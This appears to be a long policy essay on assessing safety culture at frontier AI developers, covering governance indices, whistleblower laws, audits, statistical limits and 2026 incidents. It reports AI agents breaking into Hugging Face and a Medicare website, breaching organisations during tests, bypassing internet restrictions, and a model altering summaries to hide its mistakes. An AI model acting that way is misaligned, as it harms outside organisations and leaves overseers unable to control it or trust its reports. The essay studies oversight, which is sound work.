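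One researcher made the first round of governance scores, and two others reviewed them. They discussed cases until disagreements were minimal. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can challenge the result, but they didn't report how often they had disagreed at first.

Some of the scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. They also used xAI's framework from August 2025 and the third version of Google DeepMind's, from September 2025. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. SaferAI updated its own ratings that month, so they are a better basis for judging a company today.

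### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Four of the indicators concern governance and accountability:

- **Company structure and mandate:** whether the company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit.
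- **Whistleblowing policy transparency:** how much the company publishes about its reporting channels, its protections and the outcomes of reports.
- **Whistleblowing policy quality:** how well the policy matches international good practice and the particular needs of AI safety.
- **Reporting culture and track record:** whether staff feel they can safely report concerns, judging by leaders' behaviour, evidence from third parties and past incidents.

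The last indicator is the closest to safety climate, but assessors have to infer how staff feel from leaders' conduct and public incidents. The absence of known whistleblowers is as ambiguous here as in other industries. Journalists can probably investigate some companies more easily than others, so a clean record at a company that gets little scrutiny is weak evidence of a good culture.

#### Who supplies the evidence and who grades it

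The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and assessments by other organisations. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who want to raise concerns about AI, helped with the research on policies. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing.

Companies answered this questionnaire about themselves, so it isn't a staff survey. The answers can show whether a policy exists and what it covers, but a company that punishes critics is unlikely to report it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

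Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators within an area however they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. For governance and accountability, the results were:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | F |

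Small differences between these grades may not mean much. Suppose four reviewers graded governance, and their grades for one company had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the four-point scale. The average would then have a standard error of 0.35, almost as large as the 0.4 gap between a C− and a D+. Disagreement about which indicators matter could change the companies' order, although a reviewer who is equally strict with every company wouldn't affect it. Readers can't check how far the reviewers agreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, but publishing the grades without reviewers' names would help.

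#### When policy and practice differ

Meta's result shows why it is useful to assess a company's record as well as its policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the Future of Life Institute concluded that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

The Index also found that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct or their position on legislation. This is a problem for any indicator of "tone from the top" that relies on what leaders say. A better indicator would be what they did when safety conflicted with other goals.

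xAI came second for culture in SaferAI's study, with 58%, but got an F for governance in the Index. The difference is partly one of scope, since the Index also covers the company's legal structure and its record. The evidence is also more recent. But xAI's silence may have counted against it too. The institute admits that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and a company that doesn't answer questions gives reviewers little reason to be generous.

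The other four companies covered by both assessments rank in the same order in each: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the assessments are not fully independent. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, although the Index's own reviewers assign the grades. Both assessments also rely heavily on published documents, so a company that writes good documents may score well in both.

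The institute's own views may also affect the Index. One indicator in the information-sharing section is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The institute organised that statement, and a company could have an excellent culture and still disagree with it. The indicator doesn't directly affect the governance grade, but it is a reason to look at the grades for each area instead of the overall grade.

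The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it, and that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". For anyone interested in culture, this is the Index's most important limitation. The Index is probably most useful for finding companies that lack even basic protections. For example, the institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, although no incidents had been reported there.

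### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some of these indicators into legal duties. It prohibits AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly.

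These duties create records that an assessor can check. If only five of the 30 people who made reports have received monthly updates, the assessor can find that the company has broken a specific rule without judging whether its culture is healthy. The quarterly reports also go to people who can question executives, as Bovens's accountability mechanism requires.

However, the specific protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem by accident, such as a product engineer who notices that a colleague has switched off a safeguard, have less certain protection and may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

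SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such penalties may lead companies to do more of what they promise, but note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The penalties could also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because a company can hardly ever be shown to have broken a promise to "take concerns seriously", unlike a promise to investigate every anonymous report within 30 days. If frameworks become less specific, SaferAI's scores could fall even if nothing inside the companies has changed.

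### Audits

An auditor with access to confidential records and staff could check much of what the current indicators miss. G42's framework already commits it to annual external audits of compliance. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that the company has an anonymous reporting channel without checking whether staff feel safe using it.

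Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. Its effect on culture will depend on what the auditors have to examine. If they check only whether a company follows its own framework, the audits may resemble the certification of management systems under Responsible Care, which had no clear average effect on accidents or emissions.

In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and gives nobody the power to penalise a signatory that chooses a lenient auditor or ignores the auditor's findings.

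*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most detailed proposal for auditing. It recommends that independent experts verify companies' claims about safety and security, and judge their practices against regulations, good industry practice and the companies' own policies. Auditors would assess the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and how it uses models internally before release. They could interview staff and see governance records and the allocation of computing power.

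With this access, an auditor could test several of the EU code's indicators properly. For example, she could choose a recent launch, read the objections safety staff raised, and interview the people who raised them. She should choose the interviewees herself. She could also compare the computing power the safety team received with what it had asked for.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice in AI, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors rely less on companies' statements, get more confidential information and look more broadly at risks across the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that a company had deceived them about anything important.

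That standard would be especially hard to meet for culture. Even with full access to the company, an auditor can verify that a computer log is complete more easily than that an employee is speaking freely. Combining interviews with an anonymous survey and records of what happened to past critics would make deception harder but couldn't rule it out.

The proposal lists governance and safety culture among the things that change slowly, which auditors would periodically assess in detail. A major release or serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would continuously monitor things that change quickly. The deeper assumptions that Schein described may well change slowly, but Beus and colleagues found signs that, within months, safety-climate scores became less useful for predicting injuries. An auditor should probably repeat at least a short staff survey after a major reorganisation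 or the departure of a safety leader, instead of waiting for the next full assessment.

Auditors also need to be independent of the company they are judging. Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want standard contracts that stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Payment is harder to solve, because auditors have a reason to soften bad news if the client can replace them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

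## Can evidence from older industries be carried over to AI developers?

Evidence from older industries carries over only in part. It gives good reasons to protect employees who raise concerns and to ask employees how their managers treat safety. But nobody has shown that a culture score predicts harm at an AI developer, and there are so few developers that a study like the one of American nuclear plants would be unlikely to show it. Several developers reported incidents in 2026, which researchers could use for a better test if the companies start recording them in the same way.

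### Why the lessons might carry over

Accidents in very different technologies often have similar organisational causes. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list six that recur in past disasters: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, rush constantly, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility onto operators or users. They see signs of all six in the AI industry.

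One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run, and it collapsed. This failure isn't specific to banking, because an AI developer could also change a safety test that gave an unwelcome result.

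However, lists of this kind mostly come from investigations of disasters, so they are prone to hindsight bias. The list is a good guide to what an assessor should look for, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous a rushed company is than a calm one.

The case for transfer is better for speaking up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that outsiders know about developers' practices mostly from what the developers chose or were required to disclose. An employee may therefore be the only person who both knows about a hazard and is willing to mention it. But *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers in its sample had suffered retaliation, and that fear of it had discouraged more than 40%. The sample includes only people whose cases became known, so the figures don't show what happens to an ordinary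 employee who tells her manager about a fault. Still, protecting people who speak up requires much less evidence than ranking companies by a speak-up score, because a single warning that gets through might justify the protection.

Manheim's *Safety culture for AI is important* (2023), a summary of a longer preprint, argues that other safety measures depend on culture, because audits and standards help people who care about safety but turn into box-ticking at a company where people don't. This is plausible, and it fits the weak results of certification under Responsible Care, but it would be hard to test without a measure of concern for safety that is independent of the audit.

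The most ambitious proposal would make safety culture part of the evidence for allowing a model to exist. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) want developers to show a regulator that they keep certain risks below fixed thresholds. For a major global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, their illustrative threshold is a probability of 1 in 100,000. Most of the evidence would be technical, but a developer might also need a high enough safety-culture score from independent assessors, who could work much as the IAEA's teams do at nuclear plants.

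Other industries already have methods for measuring culture. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) acknowledges that experts find organisational culture hard to define and measure, but still reviews a culture assessment at the US aviation regulator's safety office. However, there is no known way to turn a culture score into a probability. If technical tests put a risk at 1 in 50,000, a good score could bring the estimate below 1 in 100,000 only if we knew that a good culture more than halves the risk. Nuclear engineers model equipment failures and operator mistakes, rather than using culture scores, to show that a reactor design should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

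Culture evidence would fit better in Wasil's scheme as a reason to trust or distrust the technical evidence. A regulator who learns that testers are afraid to report bad results should give less weight to the good results they report.

### Can culture be installed?

Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to learn from older disasters, but they warn against assuming that a company can add culture like a part and predict its effect on risk. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers think of culture as something one can install, like an operating system. They see culture as affecting which actions people regard as legitimate. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on the airline having already decided to accept a delay or a loss for the sake of safety.

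The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather objected repeatedly, but NASA launched anyway. If a survey had asked those engineers whether staff felt free to raise concerns, they might have given a fairly good score, at least before the launch.

Appointing official critics doesn't necessarily solve this. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the rest of the team saw it as a formality. A developer could easily create a "red team" for its launch decisions and list it in its safety framework without improving those decisions.

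The same safety-culture score may go with different risks at different companies. This complicates transfer even when a regulator needs the score only to predict risk, for example to choose which company to inspect first. Suppose that 80% of safety staff at each of two developers say they can challenge a launch, but the head of safety can stop the launch at one and can only write a memo at the other. If researchers pool the two, this difference in authority will weaken any correlation between scores and incidents. A study should therefore also record what happened after people objected.

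A precedent within the technology industry partly addresses both sides' arguments. Large internet companies use site reliability engineering to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will tolerate. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up its budget, its engineers have strong grounds for delaying new features until it is stable again.

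Software companies can adopt habits from high-risk industries. Kroll and colleagues think error budgets work because leaders commit to them in advance, and because a company that values its reputation for reliability already has a reason to avoid outages. A developer could set a similar budget for unauthorised actions by its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. But much of the harm from these actions would fall on other people, so the developer would have less reason to stick to the budget when doing so became expensive.

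The history of nuclear power can also support either side. Manheim's preprint presents the reforms after Three Mile Island as a prototype for how an industry develops a safety culture. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Manheim's summary objected that the two worst reactor accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, came later. That objection is weak because neither plant was subject to the American reforms. Davis-Besse is a better counterexample because corrosion there went unnoticed for years under both INPO and the NRC.

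### Six conditions that helped in nuclear power

Several features of the nuclear industry let regulators test and use culture indicators as far as they did. AI developers share few of these features.

| Condition | American nuclear plants | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on safe performance | Wide agreement that core damage and radioactive releases are the main things to prevent | Experts disagree about which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable |
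| Precursors that can be counted | Shutdowns, equipment failures and inspection findings, with common definitions | Unauthorised actions by agents, which each company finds and defines for itself |
| Number of comparable units | 63 sites in the 2010 survey | About a dozen companies |
| Stable staff and tasks | The same plant and similar jobs for decades | New models, teams and uses within months |
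| An outside body with data | The NRC and INPO | Some legal powers to request information, and a few voluntary audits |
| Shared cost of an accident | High, as the utilities recognised after Three Mile Island | Uncertain, because competitors may gain customers |

At a workshop in January 2023, safety engineers, AI researchers and lawyers discussed what prevents the field from defining a safe AI system. The resulting white paper, *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, from CASMI, a Northwestern University centre, calls this the first challenge to overcome. Even people who recommend the same lessons from older industries disagree about what safety should cover. Wasil and colleagues would set a threshold for the risk that AI systems escape human control, while Kroll and colleagues reject questions about hypothetical future systems and want the field to concentrate on present harms.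 If a culture assessor asked staff whether "safety comes first", their answers would therefore refer to different kinds of safety.

Researchers can start work before settling this dispute. Both camps would probably agree that an agent shouldn't enter another organisation's computers without permission, and such events are specific enough for researchers to count. It is harder to establish whether they are related to the disasters people worry about, as gas leaks are to gas explosions.

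AI systems change quickly, which can undermine both safety indicators and the habits they are supposed to measure. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing. Manheim argues that most safety cultures rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit hazards people face every day but not most AI risks. A nuclear operator can practise the same emergency for years, whereas an AI developer's procedure from last year may apply to a model that nobody uses any more. Staff may then learn to ignore the rules. The same worry comes up in the discussion of *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, where one participant suggests separating the rules that matter from those that exist to avoid blame.

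Outside access is improving but still depends heavily on the companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that AI development is so opaque that it is difficult or impossible to judge whether the safety measures companies report reduce the main risks. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers let outsiders see confidential information, they usually do so under individual contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An INPO team doesn't need to negotiate such terms with each nuclear plant.

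The last condition, shared cost, is probably the most important for self-regulation. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so an accident at one didn't send its customers to another. An AI developer that suffers a damaging incident may lose business to its closest rival, which gives the rival less reason to help it improve unless an incident also brings new rules for everyone. Kroll and colleagues think the technology industry has recognised its shared interest only unevenly. There were signs of change in September 2026, when the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI backed a proposal by Anthropic to slow development (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). Paying for inspections of competitors would be more convincing, because backing a proposal takes little effort.

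Kroll and colleagues point out that AI developers face pressure from their own employees. Companies compete fiercely for leading researchers, and some leave employers they think aren't serious about safety. This gives managers a reason to care what staff think. The departures may also distort the survey, because the average answer improves once the most worried people have left.

Laws could fill several of these gaps by defining incidents and giving an outside body the right to see the data, but there would still be too few frontier AI developers to compare.

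### What can employees say about the work of AI agents?

Culture surveys are based on the assumption that accidents depend on how employees behave. That link is less direct when an AI agent takes the harmful action, but employees still decide what the agent may use, who checks what it did, and who may stop it. Their attitudes to those decisions could matter a great deal, but the usual questions about colleagues who take shortcuts would not measure them.

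A survey for AI developers should include statements such as "I have enough time to check what the agents I am responsible for have done" and "I could stop a test run without asking for permission". It should also report separately on the people who set up and monitor agents, because five of them may affect the risk more than 500 colleagues in sales.

People can't report something they haven't noticed, even in a very good climate for speaking up. Assessors can't fill that gap by relying on the agents' own reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model in training that altered its summaries in ways that hid mistakes. If the agents took the survey too, their answers would depend on how the company had trained them, and a company could train them to give favorable answers.

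AI models also do some of the checking. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using its models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Staff surveys can show whether the people who receive the results understand them and feel able to question them, but not whether the models missed any incidents. To test that, an assessor would need to check a random sample of the records by other means.

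### Twelve companies are too few

The number of companies limits what any study of culture scores could show. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation between scores and incidents has to exceed

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

in either direction, where n is the number of units and t is about 2.00 for 63 units and 2.23 for 12. That gives .25 for the 63 nuclear sites. For 12 companies, the number whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, it gives .58. The average correlations between group climate and injuries in older industries were between about .2 and .4, so a link of ordinary strength would usually go undetected.

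The number of units needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r is approximately

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A study needs about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .3 (Fisher's z of about .31). With 12 companies, the chance is only about 15%. A positive correlation in a sample that small would have to be at least .58 to be statistically significant, so a significant result would overstate the true value by nearly a factor of two or more. If the study found a correlation of exactly .30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.33 to .75, which includes a moderate negative relationship, no relationship and a strong positive one.

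Controlling for other causes raises the correlation needed for statistical significance. With 12 companies and two control variables, such as earlier incidents and model capability, the remaining correlation would have to exceed about .63.

Without a usable study of AI developers, the best available estimate comes from older industries. But the link between the indicators and safety outcomes in those industries varied so much between settings that it would be a poor guide to an AI developer, even if the developer were an ordinary workplace and the outcome were ordinary injuries.

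#### Comparing teams

Researchers could compare teams instead of companies. If each of 12 companies has 20 suitable teams, there are 240 units, which sounds like plenty. But teams in the same company share executives, models and security systems, so they aren't independent. A rough correction is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

Here N is the total number of teams, m is the number in each company, a is the share of the variation in scores that lies between companies, and b is the same share for incidents. If both shares are .3, the 240 teams give about as much information as 89 independent ones, which is just enough to detect a correlation of .3. If both are .5, they give about as much as 42.

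Comparing teams within the same company removes differences between companies in wealth, models and willingness to report. However, it only shows which teams need attention, not whether the company as a whole is safer than its rivals, which is what a regulator would most like to know. It may also be unclear which team an incident belongs to, because one team may design a test, another may run the computers and a third may be responsible for monitoring them.

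#### Measuring repeatedly

Surveying the same 12 companies every quarter for two years would produce 96 observations, but a company's score this quarter will resemble its score last quarter. If scores in successive quarters have a correlation of .8, and incident rates a correlation of .5, the 96 observations carry about as much information as 40 independent ones.

Repeated surveys are still useful because they can show whether incidents at a company become more common after its score falls. The analysis would need to compare companies within the same quarter, because every developer may search its records harder after a well-publicised incident, and reported incidents could then rise everywhere without any change in culture.

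### What the 2026 incidents could show

By autumn 2026 developers had reported enough unauthorised actions by their models to make this kind of research conceivable. OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But the reported incidents provide different kinds of evidence about the developers, and some provide very little about their culture.

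#### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and says that on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July.

The victim noticed first, which is evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was weak, at least for this test, but doesn't show why. Managers may have refused staff requests for better controls, or nobody may have thought of the problem. Only the first would be a failure of culture in the sense that surveys try to measure. An investigator could find out which happened by reading earlier messages and interviewing the people who ran the test.

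#### The late notice to Australia

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

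The delay of about 12 weeks had two parts. For the first 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known, which again suggests weak monitoring. For the next 29 days, its security team knew but the agency didn't. This second period is closer to a measure of accountability, because people at the company had to decide whether to warn someone outside before they had all the facts.

OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. The explanation is believable, and OpenAI, in the middle of a huge review, may also have lacked a procedure for notifying so many organisations. But a company that put the affected agency's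 interests first would probably have sent at least a short warning.

OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Its email went to a mailbox for public tip-offs, and the agency's cybersecurity team didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. A good indicator would therefore measure the time until the company first sends notice to a suitable contact, not the time until politicians find out.

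Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. As with near-miss reports, a regulator that only counted disclosed incidents would penalise a company for looking for them and reporting them. For the same reason, Anthropic's statement to the inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites is reassuring only if Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did.

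#### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Several incidents over a few months are stronger evidence than one of a general weakness in how a company sets up its tests. But they could share a single cause, such as one mistake copied from test to test, and would then be little better evidence than one incident. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

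#### A company's own rules for disclosure

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a possible case, and senior safety staff decide what to investigate and publish. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has no fixed timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

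The Hugging Face attack would have counted as a complex case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that cases affecting outsiders also go on the slow track, which is probably why the Medicare incident wasn't among the six reports. OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice in such cases as soon as possible. There may be good security reasons to delay the details, but the cases that matter most to outsiders are left without a deadline by which anyone could judge the company.

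OpenAI stressed that the reports don't indicate how often misalignment occurs. They would be more useful as evidence of culture if the company also told an outside body how many cases employees flagged, how many it decided not to publish, and its reasons for not publishing them. For example, if employees flagged 200 cases and OpenAI published six, the outside body should be able to check whether the other 194 were trivial.

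#### The training pauses

Both companies then stopped some of their work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again.

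A pause is better evidence than a policy, because it delays the company in a race with its competitors. It also counts against Manheim's 2023 claim that AI companies, unlike airlines or nuclear operators, don't stop for safety problems. But like the cut in bonuses at Commonwealth Bank, these pauses came after bad publicity, so they don't show whether the companies would have stopped without it.

OpenAI's September pause might be the most informative, but accounts of its cause differ. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to an incident in a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. The pause is a good sign about OpenAI's culture if the company stopped mainly because of something its own staff had just found, but a much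 weaker sign if it stopped because the earlier cases had become public.

### How a better test could work

Researchers could test whether culture scores predict incidents of this kind, but they would need at least two years and the cooperation of most frontier developers. Kroll and colleagues consider validating new governance practices a critical open problem, and people who want to use culture indicators need the same research.

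An independent contractor should run the survey and keep the individual answers. The survey should be short, because companies would have to repeat it every few months, and it should cover contract workers as well as employees if they set up or monitor agents. No team with fewer than about ten respondents should get its own score. That rule would leave some of the most important safety teams without their own scores, so the contractor would have to combine small teams that do similar work.

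All the companies need the same definition of an incident. A simple one could be any action by an AI system that affects computers or data outside its authorised task. The researchers must also decide how to count incidents. The attack described in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) could count as one incident or almost 700. Counting it as one is more sensible because the agents acted together in the same test, and its severity can be graded separately. For each incident, companies should record when it happened, who noticed it, when the company understood it and when it told the people affected.

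Raw incident counts would be unfair to companies that run more agents. If one company finds 100 incidents in five billion runs and another finds 10 in 200 million, the first has ten times as many incidents but a lower rate, at 20 per billion runs compared with 50. The rates are comparable only if both companies search equally hard, so independent reviewers should examine a random sample of runs from each by the same method.

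The researchers should choose their main indicators and outcome before they see any results. Two indicators would be enough to begin with: whether staff think managers put safety ahead of deadlines, and whether people who objected to a decision got an answer. The main outcome could be the rate of incidents over the following six months. Publishing this plan in advance would prevent the researchers from testing hundreds of combinations, as the nuclear study did, and then emphasising the ones that worked.

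They would also have to control for past incidents, as in the older industries, and for model capability. A more capable model can do things that a weaker one can't, so the company with the best models might have the most incidents even if it also has the best culture. Comparing teams that use the same model would control for most of the difference in capability.

The number of incidents also limits what a study can detect. If the lower-scoring half of the teams had 1.5 times the incident rate of the other half over the same number of runs, a study would need about 195 independent incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judging by the number of organisations that OpenAI notified, the industry could reach that total, but only by including many minor incidents, several of which may come from the same mistake.

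Companies won't hand over such data if they expect it to appear in a lawsuit or a competitor's advertisement. Masking their names, as in the 2010 nuclear survey, wouldn't be enough, because with only 12 companies readers could probably identify each one from its size or the dates of known incidents. A trusted body should therefore hold the data and publish only the combined results, while a regulator keeps the power to act on any serious danger it discovers. The body that Brundage and colleagues propose for supervising AI auditors could also do this. It should have to publish the results even if they show that the scores predict nothing.
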